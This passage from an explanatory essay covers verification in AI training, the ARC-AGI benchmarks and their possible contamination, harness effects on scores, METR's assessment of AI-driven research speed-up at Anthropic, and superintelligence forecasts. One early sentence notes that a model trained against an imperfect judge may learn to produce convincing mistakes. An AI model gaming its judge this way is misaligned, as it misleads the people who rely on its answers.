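Automatic checking allows a model to get far more practice than human grading would. In each of 200 training steps, Cheng and colleagues had the model write 16 solutions to each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million in total. A person grading them at ten minutes each would have needed more than 130 working years.

Checking also helps after training, because a system can make many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, but the extra attempts help only if something can identify a successful one.

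The next table assumes that 1% of attempts are right and shows what happens with judges of different quality.

| Judge | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 8% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones | 48% |
| Never accepts a wrong answer | 100% |

When few of the answers being judged are correct, more than nine-tenths of those accepted by a judge who is right nine times out of ten can be wrong. Training a model with such a judge may also teach it to produce convincing mistakes, because it gets a reward for any answer the judge accepts.

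Long arguments depend on checking even more. If each line of a 76,000-line proof had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, only about one such proof in 2,000 would be error-free without checking. Lean identifies the step that failed, so the system can try it again.

Checking only the final answer, as in the RL experiments, is weaker than checking a proof in Lean, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Even Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, but experts had already settled that for the Riemann hypothesis. Few other fields have such an agreed test of success. A company that wants a better marketing strategy, for example, can't write down a precise condition that every good strategy would meet.

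Other kinds of work can be ordered roughly by how quickly and reliably someone can find out whether an answer is right:

| Work | How people find out | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | software checks every step | minutes to hours |
| Programming | tests, which may miss bugs | seconds to hours |
| Laboratory science | experiments with noisy results | days to months |
| Running an organization | results with many possible causes | months to years |

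If checking matters most, AI should improve fastest near the top of the table, and developers could speed up progress elsewhere by building better simulators and tests. Wang's "experimentation" would then be a larger obstacle than his list implies, since a more intelligent system can choose better experiments but still has to wait for a clinical trial to finish. It might need fewer trials, though, which could save years.

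### The same proof without a checker

People wanted to know that the Riemann proof was correct, and they also wanted to understand it. Software can check whether the proof is correct but not whether people understand it, so the proof offers a small comparison of work with and without a reliable check.

Certifying the proof took one day. Shortening it by more than 99% took less than a week, and each change was safe to try because Lean would reject any version that no longer worked.

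Explaining the proof has gone more slowly. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page account, but several steps still lack a proof that researchers can readily follow. Others have produced versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with AI. Alpöge based his description of Claude's part of the argument on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense".

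On December 2, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page note on the central idea, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). That is quick for mathematics, and some of the delay comes from the time people take to read. So the comparison only modestly supports the view that AI is weaker where nothing can check its work.

Ordinary paid work would be a better test of Wang's claim. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects, such as design or data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the results in place of a professional's. Researchers could give each agent the background documents, software access and specialist advice that a freelancer would have, which would supply most of the know-how and plumbing on Wang's list. If agents then did about as well as professionals, Wang would be largely right. If they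 still did much worse on projects that only people can judge than on equally long ones that software can check, they would probably lack an ability that mathematics doesn't measure.

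## Measuring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

Test scores rarely reflect how much practice a system needed. The mathematics model that Cheng and colleagues trained wrote about 1.6 million practice solutions. A student who reached the same score after a few thousand problems would have learned far more from each one, and would probably learn the next subject faster too.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, not the skills themselves. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by giving it more practice, as DeepMind did when AlphaZero played against itself, or by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue. A high score may then reflect what the developers put in more than how the system would handle something new.

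### Chollet's definition

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote Chollet's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The definition takes three things into account:

- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts to practice.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it gets from practice.
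- *Generalization difficulty* is how much of the final test differs from anything in that practice.

In simplified form, each task that a system learns to a given standard contributes the following amount, and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs learn the same card game, and both end up winning 90% of their games. Program A plays 50 practice games. Program B plays 50 million, which include most of the situations that come up in the test. In made-up units:

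| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 90% | 90% |
| Priors | 1 | 1 |
| Experience | 2 | 29 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.2 | 0.01 |

By this measure, Program A showed 20 times as much intelligence as Program B in learning the game. Practice lowers Program B's measured intelligence both by adding to its experience and by leaving fewer new situations in the test. If Program B had practiced every situation in the test, the difficulty would be zero, and its win rate would be no evidence of intelligence.

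Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that could do the task, and no general method can find that program. Chollet therefore designed a test meant to keep priors and experience about equal for people and machines.

### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver must work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid.

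Every puzzle is different, so memorizing old ones shouldn't help. They use no language and require only basic ideas about objects and geometry. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024.

In the first contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles. Its program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fit the examples. When the record was 34%, ARC Prize still described the test as easy for people and impossible for modern AI. It said a solution would, at the very least, open up a completely new way of programming.

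The record reached 55.5% during the 2024 contest. The breakthrough was test-time training, which lets a model adjust its weights while it works on a puzzle. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) also reports that basic brute-force search could have reached 49% as early as 2020. A method with very little ability to learn anything else could therefore have solved almost half the test.

Ordinary language models did badly on ARC-AGI, however large they were. Scores rose sharply in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), reports that an early version of o3 scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000. ARC Prize (2025) says the test pinpointed the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorization.

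During the test, o3 had only the same few examples of each rule as a person would. It used far more computing power than seems necessary for a 30-second puzzle, but Chollet's formula doesn't count computing power. The cost soon fell, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at about 49 cents per puzzle. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to The Decoder's report *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

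### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder version in March 2025. The grids look the same, but a puzzle may involve several steps, rules that apply in sequence, or symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. ARC Prize wanted to find out whether AI reasoning would still work as puzzles became more complex. To make sure that people could solve every puzzle, it tested them on more than 400 people without special training, who took about five minutes per puzzle.

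The first AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 were close to zero. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists 0.0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% with a small model at 20 cents per puzzle. Larger commercial models scored much higher, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026.

One reason for the gains was better use of computing time on each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes *refinement loops*, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it, and tries again. ARC puzzles suit this method because any rule that fails to reproduce a puzzle's examples must be wrong.

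A program without a neural network can still solve part of ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe one that searches for short rules, guided by built-in ideas about objects and patterns. It solved 13% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computer time per puzzle.

The other likely reason for the gains is practice. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so that almost any new one would resemble something in the training data. In Chollet's formula, the model's experience goes up and the generalization difficulty goes down, but the score alone makes the model look much better at learning.

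The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with both versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3. ARC files store colors as numbers, and the foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which color. Gemini nevertheless matched them correctly, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

The trace is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data. But ARC Prize publishes 1,000 training puzzles for anyone to use, so seeing some of them isn't cheating. We also can't tell from the trace how much of Gemini's score came from practice.

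### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

Each game has at least six levels. The easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To check that two games were really different, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also made sure that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first.

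The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time.

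ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solved each one, not that the average person would score 100%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. An AI that scores 60% could therefore be more efficient than a typical person.

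AI scores rose from almost nothing to more than 60% in less than six months:

| Model | Score with ARC Prize's standard software |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

(The score for Opus 4.6 comes from the foundation's revision of its paper in April 2026. At launch the best published score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.)

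ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to better reasoning, and notes that the model translated games into algebra. GPT-6 Astra went further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next.

Another possible explanation for the gain, according to The Decoder, is that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar games. Opus 5 was the first of Anthropic's models to be in development after the format of the games became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

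A private set of puzzle games called Witness offers a partial check. Opus 5 outscored Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same type, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

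### What the software keeps between moves

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps the notes it chose to write but loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, it summarizes the older parts, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

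| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run, presumably because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again before every move.

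Bigio and Sanders had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time showed the model its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

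Whether the higher score counts as Astra's own ability depends on what the harness contributes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects a harness if someone made it for this test or put knowledge of the test into it. He accepts general features that any customer can use, as long as the results state the settings and the cost.

It is sensible to distinguish between giving a system a hand-written strategy for a game and letting it remember its own reasoning. The strategy is a prior, in Chollet's sense, that people have supplied. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had designed for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A system's memory of its own reasoning contains no knowledge of the game beyond what the system has learned. People also remember their reasoning between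 moves when they are tested.

Notes from another player supply much of the experience that a system would otherwise have to gain itself. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the software company Agno, reports that a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 on the public games after reading manuals written by GPT-5.6, which scored 100. The result shows that the smaller model can follow a good manual, which is useful, but not that it could have worked out the games for itself.

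ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness is also better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same conditions. The 62.7% is therefore the right score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 99.9% is a better measure of what Astra can do for customers who use OpenAI's own features.

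### The claim that Astra is AGI

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the arrival of AGI to this model, and TNW describes the company as declaring an AGI era based on the 99.9% score.

ARC Prize, which made the test, calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organization had said at launch, before this result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

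ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part for these games. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. But the games test only a tiny part of the skills a human can acquire. Unlike managing a restaurant, they have rules that never change, actions that always have the same effect, and a definite solution to every level.

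OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and a puzzle score can't show whether a system meets it. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

Astra's other results were mixed. According to TNW, the research firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as its predecessor at launch, with gains on long pieces of knowledge work and losses on banking support and scientific programming. The firm then replaced its index with harder versions, and within days Astra was tied for first place. Its lead was much larger on ARC-AGI-3 than on broader collections of tasks.

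### What it means when a version is solved

AI took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, at most 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months to get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI-3. A skeptic will compare this to the history of chess, because each test seemed to require general intelligence until a machine passed it, and then its makers had to design another.

That is a good reason to deny that passing any of these tests is sufficient for AGI, but the gains could still be real. Modern systems can work out a simple rule from three examples, which nearly everyone can do and earlier systems couldn't. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from better learning and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

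ARC-AGI-3's efficiency measure can't be used to settle this, because it counts only the actions taken from the first move of the game. A model that had practiced on ten million similar games would need few actions, just as Program B would quickly learn a card game similar to the one it had played 50 million times. Chollet's original definition would count that practice. The test leaves it out because outsiders don't know what is in a company's training data.

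A fair comparison would also have to count people's prior experience. An adult has spent decades handling objects and has probably played some video games. But almost none of the human testers had trained for ARC-AGI-3, while a company has a reputational incentive to train its model for it.

There is still substantial evidence of better learning. Astra earned its scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private, and the designers worked hard to make each game unlike the others. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

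Most likely, recent models really are much better at learning unfamiliar games, but practice on similar games made the improvement look larger than it was. The Witness results support the point about practice for Opus 5, but they come from one person's private test and don't cover Astra.

A stronger check would use a kind of task that nobody had published before. Researchers could give it to old and new models on the same day, with the same memory features. If the new models outperformed the old ones by about as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3, the natural explanation would be better learning. A much smaller improvement would suggest that the ARC-AGI-3 gains came from practice. Researchers could use each kind of task only once, because developers could train for it after seeing it.

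ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. These tests would be less like puzzles with a definite answer, but also harder to score.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, would keep the speed of learning as the measure but drop human-like breadth as the goal. They propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI), meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

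Their main argument is that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and recognizing objects, and we overlook everything else. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but loses easily to any good chess program. He is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general in a different sense, because it could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

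Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "general". The disagreement matters less for AI than it seems to, because AGI, as most people define it, only has to match the range of things people do, whether or not that range counts as general.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem, and argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them on fewer tasks. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share a lot, so learning one can help with another, which is roughly why GPT-3 beat the specialized programs at Winograd schemas.

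Choosing SAI as the goal would change which abilities count as necessary. A system that couldn't keep a musical rhythm would lose points on the AGI score, but it could still be an SAI if nobody considered rhythm important. It would not qualify as an SAI if it learned slowly, however many skills it already had. Continual learning, or some substitute, would matter even more than it does for AGI.

The proposal leaves open who decides what is important. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize definitions based on performance because testers would need an endless list of tasks, and they propose measuring the speed of adapting to new tasks instead. That measure is also less clear than they suggest, because someone still has to choose the new tasks, and a system's speed depends on what it has practiced before. For example, Opus 5 seemed to adapt instantly when it stated the rules of a game before its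 first move, but it may not have been adapting at all.

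## Abilities that speed up AI research, and whether superintelligence needs them

A narrow AI ability can also bring more general AI closer by helping people build the next system. A program that could only write code for AI experiments would be far from AGI. But if it let researchers test twice as many ideas, better models would probably arrive sooner, so the program would be a precursor even if it couldn't solve any puzzles.

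### The AI research loop

Researchers improve AI models by repeating a cycle:

1. They think of a change, such as a new training method.
2. They design an experiment, usually on a small model, to find out whether the change helps.
3. They write the code.
4. Computers run the experiment, which may take hours or weeks.
5. They interpret the results and decide which changes to use in the next large model.

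An AI that does one of these steps well shortens the cycle, and the resulting model may do the same step even better. This feedback is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, although people still do much of the work.

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI can improve its successors. It can write better code and designs for them, or it can produce data to train them on, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. A group of AIs can also divide up the work and use the resources this frees up to specialize further. Weak versions of this process have existed for years. For example, software that searches for better neural network designs helps with AI research and very little else.

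Genewein and colleagues also estimate how quickly the inputs to AI progress have grown. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms achieve about 3 times as much with the same amount. Together these multiply *effective compute* by about 11 a year.

AI research assistants mainly affect the algorithms. If they doubled the pace of algorithmic research, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Effective compute would then grow about 34-fold a year, which is 5.1 doublings instead of 3.5. If each doubling improves models by about the same amount, overall progress would be only about 1.45 times as fast.

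Better models do research faster, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, so the loop keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second. Suppose each generation of models does research 1.5 times as fast as the last, and each new generation takes 1.2 times as much research. Each generation then takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. If the first took 12 months, the next would take 9.6 months, then 7.7, and an infinite number of generations would fit into five years, though some physical limit would stop the process long before that. If each generation instead took 1.8 times as much research as the last, progress would slow down even though AI was getting better at research.

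Other fields suggest that the second effect can be large. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue, however, that at current growth rates, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. This calculation leaves out the computers those AI researchers would still need for their experiments.

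### Why faster coding is not the same as faster research

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest becomes the bottleneck. Let s be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. Then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that part becomes 50 times faster | Total speed-up if that part takes no time at all |
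|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

AI research could become several times faster well before AI can do all of it, though the last few percent of the work still matter a great deal. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it is fully automated.

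Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That doesn't make s 80%, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code instantly. AI has then taken over 24% of their work, and research goes only about 1.3 times as fast. The speedup would be even smaller if AI wrote mostly the easy code, or code that nobody would otherwise have written.

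Thomas Kwa of METR has modeled AI research on the assumption that it can't proceed without work other than coding. One example in the discussion of his model assumes that people spend half their time coding and half on everything else. If each idea still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produced. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

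The formula can also underestimate the benefit, because it assumes people keep working the same way. When writing code takes almost no time, a team might test twenty versions of an idea instead of arguing about which to try, so coding replaces some of the judgment. This helps less if each version needs an expensive training run.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions from unpublished AI papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, but they suggest that an AI can do the engineering in a research project without being able to produce research that experts accept.

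### What the companies and METR have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings might overstate Claude's share. Employees also use AI for much of the other 74%, so the 26% figure doesn't set a limit on the overall speedup. If that other work had continued at its old speed, research could be at most 1.35 times as fast.

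OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed some human intervention. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have a fuller AI researcher by March 2028. Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases, according to the personal newsletter *2027*.

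These are companies' descriptions of themselves. METR made the first detailed outside assessment between August and October, when its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

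The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published assessment of its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's benchmark index and newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, using other ways to analyze the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
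| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers use the models mainly as assistants. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

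In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That could be consistent with a company moving only twice as fast. The bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.7 times if 45% of the work becomes 12 times as fast. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as company productivity.

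The twofold estimate may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons that METR itself gives: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Only the unreleased models rule out that reading, and outsiders can't test them.

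Outsiders can't verify much of the other evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

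Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

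METR's finding is good evidence that research at one company has sped up, and moderate evidence that AI is the main cause. An experiment could provide much stronger evidence about the cause. For three months, a company could randomly assign half of its research teams the newest model and the other half a year-old model, with equal computing budgets. Independent researchers who didn't know which team had produced which result could then judge how much each team had improved the next model.

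### Forecasting by milestones

Forecasters use the research loop to estimate when superintelligence might arrive. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario imagined coding automation leading to superintelligence within a single year. The group's chain of milestones now runs roughly as follows:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
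| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Both research milestones compare AI working alone with people working alone, so a company could reach either and still find its human staff useful. Top-expert-dominating AI, which the group sometimes calls AGI, is a much higher standard than matching ordinary people.

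The original forecast dated the first milestone partly from a benchmark trend. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. They then added time for each ability an AI with that score might still lack, such as handling a huge codebase or working without a clear score to aim for.

Suppose the trend reached human level in January and two gaps would take six and four months to close. Adding both times gives a forecast of November, but if developers worked on both gaps at once, the date would be July. If the forecasters had missed a gap, both dates would be too early. The method at least makes each guess visible, so others can dispute one without rejecting the whole forecast.

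Another approach extends the trend in METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). GPT-5 would still fail half the tasks that take people that long, so the horizon overstates how long a task it can do reliably.

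By May 2026 the best models had time horizons of at least 16 hours. METR says its measurements beyond that length are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its tasks also tend to have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real work.

To predict when the automated coder will arrive from the trend in time horizons, forecasters must decide how long a horizon it needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what value would be enough, or whether any finite value would. An AI that could do every coding project people can do, however long, might have no finite horizon. The AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) discusses the related question of when time horizons "go infinite".

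In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that he thought the milestone required from three years to one. If horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, that change alone would bring the milestone forward by six or seven months.

The group has since come to prefer *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The result is very sensitive to the starting point:

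| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Time until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4 (average in an Anthropic staff survey) | 2.7 | 13 months |

METR thinks its own study underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey probably overestimates it. METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey because its sample was small, its wording was flawed, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

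### The latest forecasts

In August, the forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. The METR report came out less than three months later, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

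All of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
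| extend employees' estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| use the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weak evidence because most of the methods depend on recent figures from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace over the past year was unusual, most of the dates would be wrong for the same reason. The group should also have been cautious because its methods gave similar dates in August, and a large surprise still followed.

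The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable trends had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. But by the METR estimate, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. So the scenario overestimated progress on most of the trends and, if METR is right, underestimated the acceleration caused by AI, which matters most for the research loop.

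In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He argues that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date greatly. Mother Jones reports that many premises of these forecasts remain strongly disputed, and that most people in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

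### What superintelligence requires beyond AGI

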